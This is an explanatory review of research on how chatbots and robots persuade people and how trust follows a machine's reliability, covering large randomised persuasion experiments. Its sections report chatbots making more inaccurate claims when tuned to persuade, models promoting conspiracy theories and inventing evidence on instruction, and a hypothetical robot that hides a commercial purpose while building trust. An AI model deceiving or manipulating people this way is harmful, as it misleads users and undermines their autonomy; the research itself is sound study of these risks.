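# Influence by Conversation and Trust from Reliability: How Robots and Chatbots Change What People Believe and Do

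## What counts as influence by communication, and what trust means here

A conversational robot is a machine that talks with people by voice or text. Some have a body, and "chatbot" is the usual name for one without. Researchers ask two linked questions about these machines. The first is whether a machine can change what people believe and do through communication alone. The second is how a person's trust in a robot changes with the robot's record of success and failure.

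An everyday example shows how influence by communication and trust are connected. A household robot has correctly reminded its owner of every appointment for a year. One morning it announces a dentist appointment at three o'clock, but the appointment card on the refrigerator lists two o'clock. The owner does not check the card, leaves at half past two and misses the appointment. The robot influenced the owner only by speaking, without using physical force or offering anything. If it had been wrong every other week, the owner would probably have checked the card first.

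### Influence by communication alone

A machine influences someone by communication alone when what it says or signals changes their belief or conduct, without force, payment or any other action on the world. For example, a robot might keep its owner at home by convincing them that the street is icy, whereas locking the front door would be force. Signals such as a chime or a warning light count, and so does silence once the owner has learned to expect a reminder whenever something is due.

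The research literature draws a similar boundary. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a paper on how AI agents steer one another, treats influence as indirect, working through the target's reasoning and decisions rather than physical force. It distinguishes persuasion from coercion, which works by threatening and imposing costs. A bare threat from a chatbot is therefore a borderline case, because it consists of words but works only if the listener expects a real cost. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes nudging as altering the setting in which a person chooses. Nudging is not influence by communication when it takes physical action, as when a robot moves the biscuits to the top shelf.

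A broader definition is useful because influence can be unintended. *Inter-Agent Influence* covers only strategic and deliberate steering. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* reserves "manipulation" for persuasion that deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and autonomy, and "deception" for deliberately causing false beliefs. The mistaken dental reminder fits none of these definitions because nobody meant to mislead the owner, yet the owner acted on a false belief. A definition by effect includes honest advice, lies and mistakes. It leaves open whether a given change was legitimate, which is often hard to decide. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) contrasts manipulation, which works without the person's full awareness, with honest argument that a person authentically accepts, and acknowledges that the two are hard to separate in practice.

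Communication can have three results, which need different measurements. The first is a changed opinion, such as the owner's new belief that the appointment is at three. Experimenters usually measure this with a questionnaire and compare the answers with those of a control group that gets no persuasive message. The second is a changed choice, such as leaving at half past two, which requires observing what people do. The third is a changed habit of checking. At some point during the year, the owner stopped looking at the card. To detect that, an experimenter has to record how often people look, or plant an error and see who catches it.

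One of these results can occur without the others. A person may shift a few points on an opinion scale and still vote as before, or follow a reminder they half doubt because going along is easier than looking it up. People may also gradually stop checking what the machine tells them, even if no single message changed their minds, and this does harm only when the machine is wrong.

### Trust and its three bases

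Much of this research uses a definition of trust from engineering. In their 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, Lee and See defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent can be a machine or another person. Trust requires both conditions. An owner does not need to trust the robot about a dentist appointment if they have just read the appointment card, and so are not uncertain, or if they do not care about the appointment, and so have nothing to lose.

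Lee and See sorted the information on which people base trust into three kinds. Performance is what the machine does now and has done in the past, including its reliability, which is the share of tasks it performs correctly. Process is how the machine works and whether that suits the situation. A robot that reads appointments from the dentist's booking system gives better grounds for trust than one that guesses from last year's dates, even if both have been right so far. Purpose is why someone built the machine and whether people are using it as its designers intended. In trust between people, the counterpart of purpose is goodwill, including whether the other person has a motive to lie. If a chain of dental clinics paid the robot's maker for every visit, that would be information about purpose that people could not learn by counting correct reminders.

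A record of success is direct evidence of a robot's performance but only weak, indirect evidence of its purpose. Evidence favours one explanation over another only to the extent that it is more likely under that explanation. A robot that is right 99% of the time gives fifty correct reminders in a row with a probability of about 0.6, while one that is right 80% of the time does so about once in 70,000 attempts. The run therefore favours the more reliable robot by roughly 42,000 to 1. But suppose two robots are both right 99% of the time, and one is built to serve its owner while the other is built to win the owner's confidence before recommending an expensive treatment. Both are equally likely to produce the run, so it leaves the owner's odds between them unchanged. The record does help if the second robot sometimes reveals its purpose, but only a little. If it slanted one reminder in a hundred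 in a way the owner would notice, fifty clean reminders would shift the odds by a factor of only about 1.7.

People seem to distinguish between the bases of trust to some degree. Lee and See describe an experiment in which participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and rated their trust on separate scales. Changes in the system's performance explained more of the variation in ratings of performance than in ratings of process or purpose. People can also trust a system's purpose before they have seen much of its performance. In another experiment that Lee and See review, operators read a description of what the automation was for and began with a high level of faith in it.

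In Lee and See's account, a machine embodies its designers' intentions and has no goodwill of its own. They add that people may still credit a machine with motives as it takes on human characteristics such as speech. It is uncertain how far people do this. *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance* (2025) suggests that they do it partly. People may consciously treat a capable machine's language as intended while their brain responses still reflect its artificial origin.

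The three bases are better established as a way of sorting information than as a tested account of causes. Lewis, Sycara and Walker (2018), in *The Role of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, found the scheme plausible but noted that evidence for the bases other than performance consisted mostly of correlations between questionnaire answers and use of the machine.

### What people report and what they do

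Trust is an attitude, while reliance is the act of following the machine's advice or leaving it in control. Lee and See place the two at different points in a chain that runs from beliefs to attitudes to intentions to behaviour. Other factors also affect whether trust leads to reliance. An operator, meaning someone who supervises an automated system and can take over from it, may trust the system but not use it because there is no time to switch it on. Another may distrust it but rely on it anyway because they have too much other work. People who are confident in their own skill are also more inclined to do the job by hand.

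Some researchers instead define trust as an intention. In an influential 1995 definition, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman described it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party. Lee and See object that a researcher who counts an intention or an action as trust cannot tell the effect of trust from the effects of workload or self-confidence.

Experiments show why people's ratings of a machine need to be distinguished from their behavior toward it. Lewis and colleagues cite work in which a robot's errors did not change whether participants followed its advice, and other work in which errors lowered participants' ratings of a robot's reliability and trustworthiness. A researcher's conclusion about whether errors matter would therefore have depended on which of the two they measured. Lee and See report the opposite mismatch, in which people say they prefer an automated aid to a human one but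 are more likely to reject its help.

Trust is also hard to measure. According to Lewis and colleagues, most questionnaires on trust in automation were created for a single study, and only three had been systematically developed and validated. Many studies measured no attitude and inferred trust from use. Some critics dismissed the concept as an unfalsifiable "folk model". Lewis and colleagues answer that trust belongs in an explanation only if it predicts people's behavior better than the machine's reliability alone does.

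### Calibration

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Overtrust is more trust than the machine's abilities justify, and undertrust is less. Both have drawbacks. Lee and See give the example of paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit.

Suppose a robot gives 100 reminders, 80 of them right, and its owner follows all 100, including the 20 wrong ones. If the owner expected all 100 to be right, their trust (100%) exceeded the robot's reliability (80%) by 20 percentage points, which is overtrust. If the owner expected about 80 to be right and followed them all anyway, their trust was calibrated, and whether following every reminder was sensible is a separate question.

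Following all 100 reminders may have been appropriate, even though only 80 were right. Following 80 and ignoring 20 at random, to match reliance to reliability, would make things worse. If each reminder concerned a choice between two times, and ignoring it meant acting on the other time, the owner would be right 64 times by following and 4 times by ignoring, for a total of 68 instead of 80. For this reason, Lee and See accept that relying on an imperfect machine can be appropriate even though some outcomes will be wrong. The owner needs a better source that doesn't take too long to check. If a wrong reminder wastes an hour, each unchecked reminder wastes 12 minutes on average, so a one-minute look at the card is well worth it. If a wrong reminder wastes only two minutes, the average loss is 24 seconds, and looking at the card takes more time than it saves.

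An overall accuracy figure can also hide where the errors are. If 60 of the 100 reminders concerned daily medicines and were all correct, and the other 40 concerned appointments that a clinic could move and half of those were wrong, the robot would still be right 80% of the time. An owner who trusted the medicine reminders and checked only the appointments would catch every error with 40 checks. Lee and See call this trust functionally specific because it depends on what the machine does well or badly and doesn't apply to the machine as a whole.

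### Where the questions came from

The question of what counts as influence by communication draws heavily on research at Stanford University into whether people treat computers as social partners. *Computers Are Social Actors* (Nass, 1992) summarised experiments in which people judged computers by social rules such as "praise of others is more valid than praise of self". Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass gathered such results in *The Media Equation* (1996), named for its claim that media equal real life. They argued that everyone responds this way automatically, including experienced computer users.

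The best-known experiment tested whether people are polite to computers. A computer tutored students, tested them and praised its own teaching. The students then rated it, either on the same machine or on an identical one in another room. The ten students who answered on the same machine gave it an average of 5.6 on a ten-point index, against 4.5 from the ten who used the other machine, as if being polite to it. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the procedure with 132 people and found an average of 5.7 in both groups. She proposes that the effect occurs with new technology and wears off, but allows that participants today may assume that all computers share data, so both groups may have been polite.

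A later preprint, *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect*, found no effect in adults aged 18 to 29 but did find one in older adults, especially those aged 43 to 51. This fits the familiarity explanation, but other differences between the age groups could also account for it. Researchers disagree about whether chatbots are still new enough to produce the effect. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* expects that they are, and points out that they give richer social cues than a desktop computer could. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) raises the separate problem that the original experiments mostly involved single sessions with computers that followed fixed rules, whereas current chatbots adapt to the user and carry information forward. Xu et al. (2023) pooled earlier experiments on robots with bodies and found that social cues had small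 effects overall on trust and on the sense of a social presence, though facial expression and movement had larger effects. *One size fits all?* found that people behaved less considerately towards robots than towards humans.

The claim that everyone automatically treats every computer as a person therefore no longer holds, but the narrower claim that social cues from some machines affect some people still does. The difference matters mainly when researchers apply findings about human persuaders, or about trust between friends, to machines, because those findings may not hold there. An experiment can directly measure whether a chatbot changes minds, whatever the reason.

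The second question came from research on control rooms. From 1987, Bonnie Muir studied operators' trust in automatic controllers, and built her model from two existing accounts of trust between people. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) trace to her the idea that trust begins with an accurate mental picture of the system, which lets the operator understand and predict its behaviour. Much of the later work used microworlds, simplified versions of a real plant or vehicle in which an experimenter can set the number and timing of faults.

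Evidence on the two questions now comes in six kinds, each with its own limits.

| Kind of evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised conversations with a chatbot | That a conversation caused a change in opinion or choice, and how large the change was | Whether the change lasts in ordinary life; what a long record of good advice adds |
| Laboratory work with speaking robots | Which features of a robot's voice, wording or body alter people's responses | Whether responses to a brief, staged meeting carry over to the home |
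| Operator studies | How trust and reliance follow successes and faults that the experimenter controls | Whether the same pattern holds for advice on opinions or personal decisions |
| Theory | What follows from stated assumptions about records, beliefs and motives | Whether real people and machines meet the assumptions |
| Experiments in which a trusted machine misleads | Whether people follow wrong advice when they could have noticed the error | How often machines in use give such advice |
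| Accidents and deployed use | That reliance on a faulty machine has done harm under real conditions | How common such harm is, and how much of it is due to trust |

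## Randomised text conversations: how far beliefs move

The most direct evidence that a machine can change minds through communication alone comes from experiments in which people exchange typed messages with a chatbot, often for about ten minutes. The chatbots are large language models, systems such as ChatGPT that learned to write from huge amounts of text. They can only write to participants, so if people's opinions change more than they would have anyway, the conversation is the cause.

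### How the experiments work

A participant first rates their agreement with a statement, such as a proposed government policy, on a scale from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns them to a chat in which the other side tries to persuade them or, in the control group, to a chat about a neutral topic. Afterwards they rate the statement again, and the researchers compare the average second ratings of the two groups.

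Suppose both groups start at an average of 40. The group that had the persuasive chat ends at 53, and the control group ends at 41. The effect is 12 points rather than 13, because ratings rose by a point even without persuasion. People often answer a little differently the second time because they thought about the question in between. Random assignment means the groups differ only by chance in age, politics and everything else, including things nobody measured.

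Papers usually give the result in percentage points, meaning points on the 100-point scale, not the share of people who changed sides. An average effect of 12 points could mean that everyone moved by 12, or that a quarter moved by 48 and the rest didn't move. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, asked people for a new rating after every message from the chatbot. In a small sample of 84 people, about half barely moved. The others moved a long way early in the conversation and then partly back.

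### Chatbots against human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders. The team ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people on the receiving end, and registered their plans before collecting the data. Studies 1 to 3 measured opinions on ten British policy questions, and the fourth measured donations to charity. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a human or a machine. The persuasive chats on policy typically lasted 14 minutes. The AI persuaders were several leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to argue from facts and evidence.

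| Human persuaders | Selection and preparation | Their effect against the control group (points) | The AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 laypeople | Recruited online, no preparation | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 selected laypeople | Top performers among 1,154 entrants in a four-round persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Typically about 10,000 conversations in their careers; saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
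| 56 elite debaters | Semi-finalists or better at major international competitions; chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The two figures in each row add up to about 12.9 points, which is the AI's own effect. The researchers gave the humans incentives to try hard, including prizes of up to £1,000 for the best in every group except the ordinary laypeople. Of the people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group.

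Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to help the debaters catch up. In Study 2, 43 of them returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could chat with the AI that had beaten them, see which of their own conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written at any point in their place. Afterwards they wrote about a fifth more per message and made about half as many factual claims again. Their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance. The AI's lead over them narrowed from 6.0 to 4.1 points, partly because the AI itself did slightly less well in the second study. (The 6.0 compares the debaters with the AI in Study 1 alone, whereas the 4.6 in the table compares them with the AI's average over all three studies.)

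The comparison was somewhat uneven because the software stopped people from pasting in prepared text and from typing while they waited for a reply. A canvasser who could paste in prepared answers might have done better.

The researchers paid their participants, which raises the more general objection that they were a captive audience. Payment explains why people turned up, but it explains less well why they kept talking. In a large British experiment in 2025, participants could collect their fee after two exchanges, yet conversations averaged seven exchanges and nine minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues also found a clear AI lead in 45 of the 49 subgroups they examined, and in people's first sessions as well as later ones. Neither finding covers people who would never agree to discuss politics with a stranger online. The experiments therefore measure how a conversation affects the people who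 have it, which is only part of the effect a chatbot could have on a whole population.

### The test of speed and length

Elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in less than a second. To find out whether this advantage in speed and length explained the AI's lead, Hackenburg and colleagues added a version of the AI that had to write at human speed and length.

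The researchers could easily impose the delay, but the models followed word limits only loosely. They therefore reset the limit each day to bring the running average closer to the debaters'. For example, if the target was 51 words and the first half of the sample had averaged 60, the researchers would ask for 42 in the second half. The final average was 55 words, with a delay of 92 seconds.

Under these limits, the AI tied with the coached debaters. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, and the 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 1.7 points in the debaters' favour to 1.6 in the AI's. The unrestricted AI did 4.2 points better than the restricted one. Participants were randomly assigned to one version or the other, so the limits caused this difference. Shorter conversations cannot explain it, because conversations with both versions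 lasted about six and a half exchanges.

The restriction mattered mostly because it reduced the amount of information in each conversation. Participants' ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. Their ratings of how well the other side understood them and how much they enjoyed the chat fell by only about half as much. Fact-checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

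The number of claims is probably not the whole explanation. The gain from coaching implies that the debaters went from roughly three claims per conversation to between four and five. The restricted AI made about 12 but was only as persuasive as they were, so each of the debaters' claims seems to have had more effect. Hackenburg and colleagues also compared humans and AI at an equal number of claims, with the restricted AI included. They estimated that humans were 1.4 points ahead, although that gap could be due to chance.

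The test also changed speed and length together, so it cannot separate their effects. A long reply that arrives at once gives the reader more facts, but it may also leave them less opportunity to think of counterarguments. The test does show that the AI's lead over these debaters depended on writing more text, faster, because the AI was not more persuasive than they were when it had to match their speed and length.

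### What makes a chatbot more persuasive, and the cost in accuracy

The idea that conversations persuade people through information came from an earlier and larger project. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. They varied the models' size, training and instructions, and whether the models had information about the person they were talking to. They also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims, using an automated system whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers.

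| What the researchers compared | Change in persuasive effect (points) | What happened to accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A model with ten times the computing power used in training | +1.6 | Larger models were more accurate when the later training was the same |
| A newer version of GPT-4o against an older one | +3.5 | Accurate claims fell by 12.5 percentage points |
| Choosing, from at least 12 draft replies, the one predicted to persuade most (open models) | +2.3 | Accurate claims fell by 2.2 percentage points |
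| Further training on successful persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.3, possibly chance | Accurate claims rose by 4.9 percentage points |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, against a basic instruction to persuade | +2.3 | With the newer GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate, against 78% under other instructions |
| Personal information about the participant | +0.4 | Not separately reported |

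Training and instructions mattered more than many people had expected, and personal targeting mattered less. The two versions of GPT-4o were thought to be about the same size, so the 3.5-point difference between them probably came from the later stage of training, in which a developer shapes how a model responds. The method of choosing among draft replies raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, which matched or exceeded the effect of the older GPT-4o. A group without a large company's resources could therefore build a persuasive chatbot.

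Instructions to tell stories or appeal to the participant's moral values worked less well than the instruction to give information. On average, each extra factual claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) estimated that the density of claims explained 44% of the variation in effects across all conditions.

Most of the claims were true, with 81% scoring above 50 on a 100-point accuracy scale. But several of the changes that made a model more persuasive also made it less accurate. With the combination of features that the researchers estimated to be most persuasive, the effect was 15.9 points and almost 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 9.4 points and 16% in the average condition.

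To test whether the explanation is that false claims are more convincing than true ones, because they can be made up to suit the argument, the researchers told one large model to use fabricated information. The share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, and persuasion did not improve. This suggests that inaccuracy is a by-product. A model pushed to produce more supporting facts may run short of good ones and start to include bad ones. But the test was weak, because the instruction changed the share of false claims so little. The further training in the table also shows that accuracy can improve without a loss of persuasiveness.

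People in these conversations are poor at detecting falsehoods. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants whether the other side had lied or made things up, and compared their answers with the fact-check. The correlation was 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and just as closely associated with participants feeling that they had learned a lot.

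Studies differ on how much the conversation itself adds. In the 2025 experiments, a chat was between 41% and 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, a gain of about three points. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither interaction nor tailoring to the individual was clearly more persuasive than a generic message. The two results on tailoring are compatible, because an advantage of less than half a point would be hard to detect in most experiments. The results on interaction are harder to reconcile, because the two teams used different issues, countries and kinds of conversation.

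### Policies, candidates and convictions

A 13-point shift on a policy that someone has rarely thought about may be weak evidence of how far beliefs that matter to them would move. Experiments on elections partly test this. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to chatbots that argued for one of the two leading candidates in recent American, Canadian and Polish elections. In the American experiment, 2,306 people placed themselves on a scale from full support for Kamala Harris to full support for Donald Trump.

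Americans' views of the presidential candidates moved by only about three points, according to a summary in the referee reports on the paper. The same team also ran an experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, and support moved by 10 to 23 points, depending on the subgroup. Most Americans had heard a great deal about both candidates and probably much less about psychedelics. David Rand, a senior author, told Scientific American that the shift on the candidates was "not a huge effect", though larger than one would expect from campaign advertisements. The shifts in Canada and Poland were larger than the shift on the American candidates.

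One referee pointed out that a committed supporter who goes from 100 to 98 has barely changed their view, and asked how many people had crossed the midpoint. This is a fair criticism of any average on such a scale, because a three-point shift could come from a few undecided people who changed their minds or from many partisans who became slightly less committed. Only the undecided would be likely to affect an election. The participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), which might have made them more resistant than people would be outside an experiment, or more willing to play along.

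Conspiracy theories are a harder case, but belief in them fell by about 20% on average in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). The study asked 2,190 believers to describe a theory and their reasons for accepting it, and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo replied to those reasons. Many psychologists had believed that people hold conspiracy theories to satisfy emotional needs and so ignore contrary evidence, but Costello, Pennycook and Rand suspected that the evidence had not been specific enough. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the chatbot's checked claims as true and none as false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. Strong convictions can therefore move a good deal when the chatbot can answer the reasons behind them. The small shift on presidential candidates may reflect how familiar the arguments were as much as how deeply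 people felt.

### Strengthening false beliefs

In the 2024 dialogues, the chatbot argued for the side that the facts supported. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot could also move people towards believing conspiracy theories. Each of the 3,996 American participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the chatbot was randomly assigned to argue for or against it. An automated fact-check rated about nine in ten of these theories as false.

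In the first experiment, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o from which they had removed nearly all the safeguards. Belief started at an average of 55 out of 100. It rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The difference in size between these two shifts could be due to chance. The experiment had no neutral group, because earlier experiments had found almost no change after neutral chats. But general drift could not have moved belief in opposite directions in two randomly formed groups.

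The ordinary version of GPT-4o, with its safeguards in place, promoted the theories nearly as well. It raised belief by 11.9 points and complied with the instruction to do so in 97% of conversations.

In the first experiment, people rated the chatbot that misled them as more collaborative than the one that argued against the theory, and its arguments as stronger and more informative. Their trust in generative AI rose by 0.52 on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.37 in the other group. This is probably because participants had chosen theories they found partly believable, so the misleading chatbot confirmed their suspicions while the other challenged them. Trust can therefore rise within a single conversation because a machine is agreeable, even when what it says is false.

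Truth did have some advantages. Among participants who heard the case against the theory, 16% moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. When participants learned that the chatbot had misled them and a second AI conversation rebutted its false claims, their belief fell to 5.8 points below where it had started. This correction came immediately and addressed each claim, which rarely happens when someone is misled outside an experiment.

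Instructing a chatbot to be accurate could restore much of the advantage of true claims over false ones. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, the amount it raised belief fell to 4.6 points, while it still lowered belief by about 11. In 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote the theory, it didn't, and often argued against it instead. In the rest, it was less persuasive than before but could still mislead using only true statements, which checking claims one at a time would not catch. For example, a list of real government secrets can make an imaginary one seem likely.

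A final experiment with newer models found large differences between models from different developers. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points when told to promote a theory and allowed to invent evidence. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued the other side, and belief fell by 14 points. A developer can therefore build a capable model that resists such instructions.

### How long the changes last

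Most of the effect of a single conversation fades, but some of it can last for weeks or months. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) contacted participants in their policy experiments again after a month and found that between 36% and 42% of the original shift remained. In the American election experiment, about 34% remained after 41 days, according to a referee's summary. In the experiments of Costello and colleagues (2024), the drop in conspiracy belief was still present two months later.

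In the longest follow-up, in September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants in their comparison of AI and human persuaders to rate the same policies again. The 2,782 people who did so had held their conversations between five and ten months earlier. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points. Unlike the main experiments, the follow-up was not preregistered.

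These results weaken the objection that participants only said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. A control group that chats about a neutral topic does not remove this problem, because only the people who have just read ten minutes of arguments for a policy can guess which answer the experimenter hopes for. But people are unlikely to keep up a polite answer for ten months, so at least some of the original change was probably real. The objection also does not explain well why the AI outperformed human persuaders, since people who talked to a human could guess the purpose just as easily.

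Costello and colleagues (2026) give another reason to doubt that participants were simply trying to please the researchers. In their last experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post about the conspiracy theory and said how likely they would be to share it. The chatbots that promoted theories raised belief substantially but had little effect on these posts, which should also have changed if participants were only trying to please. Politeness may still have affected the immediate ratings somewhat. The follow-up is evidence that the 1.9 points that lasted were real opinion change, but it cannot show how much of the other 11 points was real change that faded.

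The importance of an effect that shrinks this much depends on how often people have such conversations. All the experiments described here measured the effect of one or a few sessions. If someone talks to the same chatbot every day, each conversation might renew the effect before it disappears, or the person might become harder to persuade as the arguments grow familiar.

### Persuasion without a track record

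In all of these experiments, the participants had no history with the chatbot and would probably never deal with it again. Evidently a machine can influence a person by making a persuasive case on the spot, without a record of success with them.

When Costello and colleagues (2026) pooled their four experiments, people who reported more trust in AI changed their beliefs more in whichever direction the chatbot argued. Frequent users of AI changed theirs less, perhaps because they had seen it make mistakes. Both findings are correlations, so other differences between people could explain them. But even people who strongly distrusted AI changed their minds in the 2024 conspiracy dialogues, according to Nieman Lab's *An AI chatbot helped Americans who believe in conspiracy theories* (2024).

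People's beliefs about a chatbot's purpose also seem to affect how much it persuades them. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was less persuasive in correcting people's misconceptions about economics when they had reason to think it was politically biased. This fits Lee and See's view that people judge a machine by why someone built it as well as by how well it performs.

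The lack of history also limits the comparison with humans. The human persuaders were strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the AI's lead may not hold against persuaders people already know and trust, such as a friend or a family doctor. A chatbot that someone has used successfully for a year might gain a similar advantage. To measure that advantage, an experimenter would have to randomly assign people to see the chatbot succeed or fail at other tasks before it tried to persuade them.

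## Randomised conversations that end in a real choice

People can change a stated opinion and still behave as before, so researchers have also run randomised experiments that end in an action, such as signing a petition, giving away money or choosing a product. Chatbots substantially changed what people did in these experiments, but the conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most action.

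### Signing a real petition

The largest of these experiments used petitions that British organisations were running at the time, for causes such as nuclear disarmament, voting reform and the treatment of farmed pigs. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 UK adults in two rounds, in September 2025 and March 2026.

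Each participant first rated their support for one petition and for the organisation behind it. A computer then randomly assigned them to one of two chats. In one, a leading language model tried to get them to sign the petition without revealing that aim. The other was about a neutral topic such as recycling. The chats lasted about seven minutes on average. To sign, a participant had to open a separate website, enter their name and email address, agree to receive emails from the organisation and press a button. They could give up at any point, and the researchers counted only people who completed every step.

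| Action | Effect in September 2025 | Effect in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signing the petition | +12.8 percentage points | +19.7 percentage points |
| Directing charity money to the organisation instead of an alternative | +11.3 percentage points | +6.1 percentage points |
| Donating part of a study bonus of £0.50 to £4 | +4.9% of the bonus, or about 8p | Not measured |
| Clicking a button up to 100 times to raise 3p per click | +2.3 clicks | Not measured |

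The effect on signing is a difference in the percentage of people who signed, not a shift on an opinion scale. An effect of 12.8 points means about 13 more people in every 100 signed than in the control group.

The effects on donations and effort were much smaller. The extra clicks raised about 7p per person, and when the researchers left out a petition on child poverty, they could no longer distinguish the effect on clicking from zero. One reason may be that the chatbot's task was to get a signature, so any extra money was a side effect.

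It is not clear why the effect on signing was larger in March. By then the researchers had switched to newer models, replaced two of the eight petitions and added strategies meant to prompt action. The new strategies cannot fully explain the increase, because the one strategy used in both rounds, giving facts about the issue, also had a larger effect in the second (about 16 points, compared with 12 in the first).

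Some participants may have signed to please the researchers, and people might feel less pressure to do that outside a study. Even so, these signatures come from real people who will get the organisation's emails.

### Why changing minds and prompting action can come apart

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues also tested whether the chatbots that changed opinions most were the best at getting signatures. In September they combined five models with three kinds of instruction to make 15 versions of the persuasive chat, and calculated each version's effect on support for the petition and on signing it. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05. In March, across eight persuasion strategies, it was 0.18. The correlation would be close to 1 if the same qualities in a conversation both convinced people and got them to act.

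These correlations compare versions of a chatbot rather than individual people, so they are compatible with the fact that someone who supports a petition is more likely to sign it than someone who opposes it. But they cast doubt on whether the best way to change opinions is also the best way to change behaviour.

Fifteen versions and eight strategies are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. By a standard calculation, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.47 to 0.55 for the versions and from −0.60 to 0.79 for the strategies. To be distinguishable from zero, a correlation would have to be above roughly 0.5 with 15 versions and 0.7 with eight strategies. The results therefore rule out a near-perfect match between the two effects, but not a moderately strong relationship.

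Noise also makes a relationship harder to see. Each of the 15 versions had only about 430 participants, so chance could easily move its signing rate by two points in either direction. If the true signing rates differed by only a few points, errors that large would mix up the versions' order.

Direct comparisons between strategies are better evidence, because each includes hundreds or thousands of people. In September, giving facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's ratings vary, while a mix of other instructions raised it by 0.07. Yet the two approaches increased signing by nearly the same amount, 12 and 13 points respectively. In March, giving facts was among the best of the eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures, at 16.2 points compared with about 20 for the others.

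Participants' reports of how much they had learned show the same pattern. Across the 15 versions, reported learning had a correlation of 0.87 with the effect on support (confidence interval about 0.64 to 0.96) and −0.15 with the effect on signing (about −0.61 to 0.39). The intervals don't overlap, even with so few versions. The earlier finding that chatbots persuade by supplying many factual claims therefore seems to hold for opinions but not for this kind of action.

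It is less clear what does produce action. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and leading them through a series of growing commitments raised it by 20.6. A chatbot that could combine all the strategies raised it most, by 23.7 points. But even the least effective strategy raised it by about two-thirds as much, so having the conversation at all affected signing more than the choice of strategy did.

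The gap between opinion and action probably arose because the two effects occurred in different people. Opinions changed mostly among participants who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who did. Someone who already rates protecting trees at six out of seven has little left to be convinced of, but may never have got round to signing anything, and a short conversation can prompt them to. Someone who starts at two may move to three after hearing new facts and still not want to sign. Political scientists call getting supporters to act mobilisation and changing people's opinions persuasion.

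The researchers checked whether the pattern arose only because supporters were already near the top of the scale, and concluded that it did not. But the split by prior support was exploratory, so it deserves less weight than the analysis of overall effects on signing, which they had planned in advance.

### Raising money for charity

After their contests over policy opinions, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether an AI could also outdo professional persuaders at raising donations. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and raised money for the same charity by text chat. They competed against Claude Opus 4.6, which was told to give concrete facts about what an individual donation would achieve. Each of the 2,888 potential donors had a £1 bonus and could donate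 any part of it.

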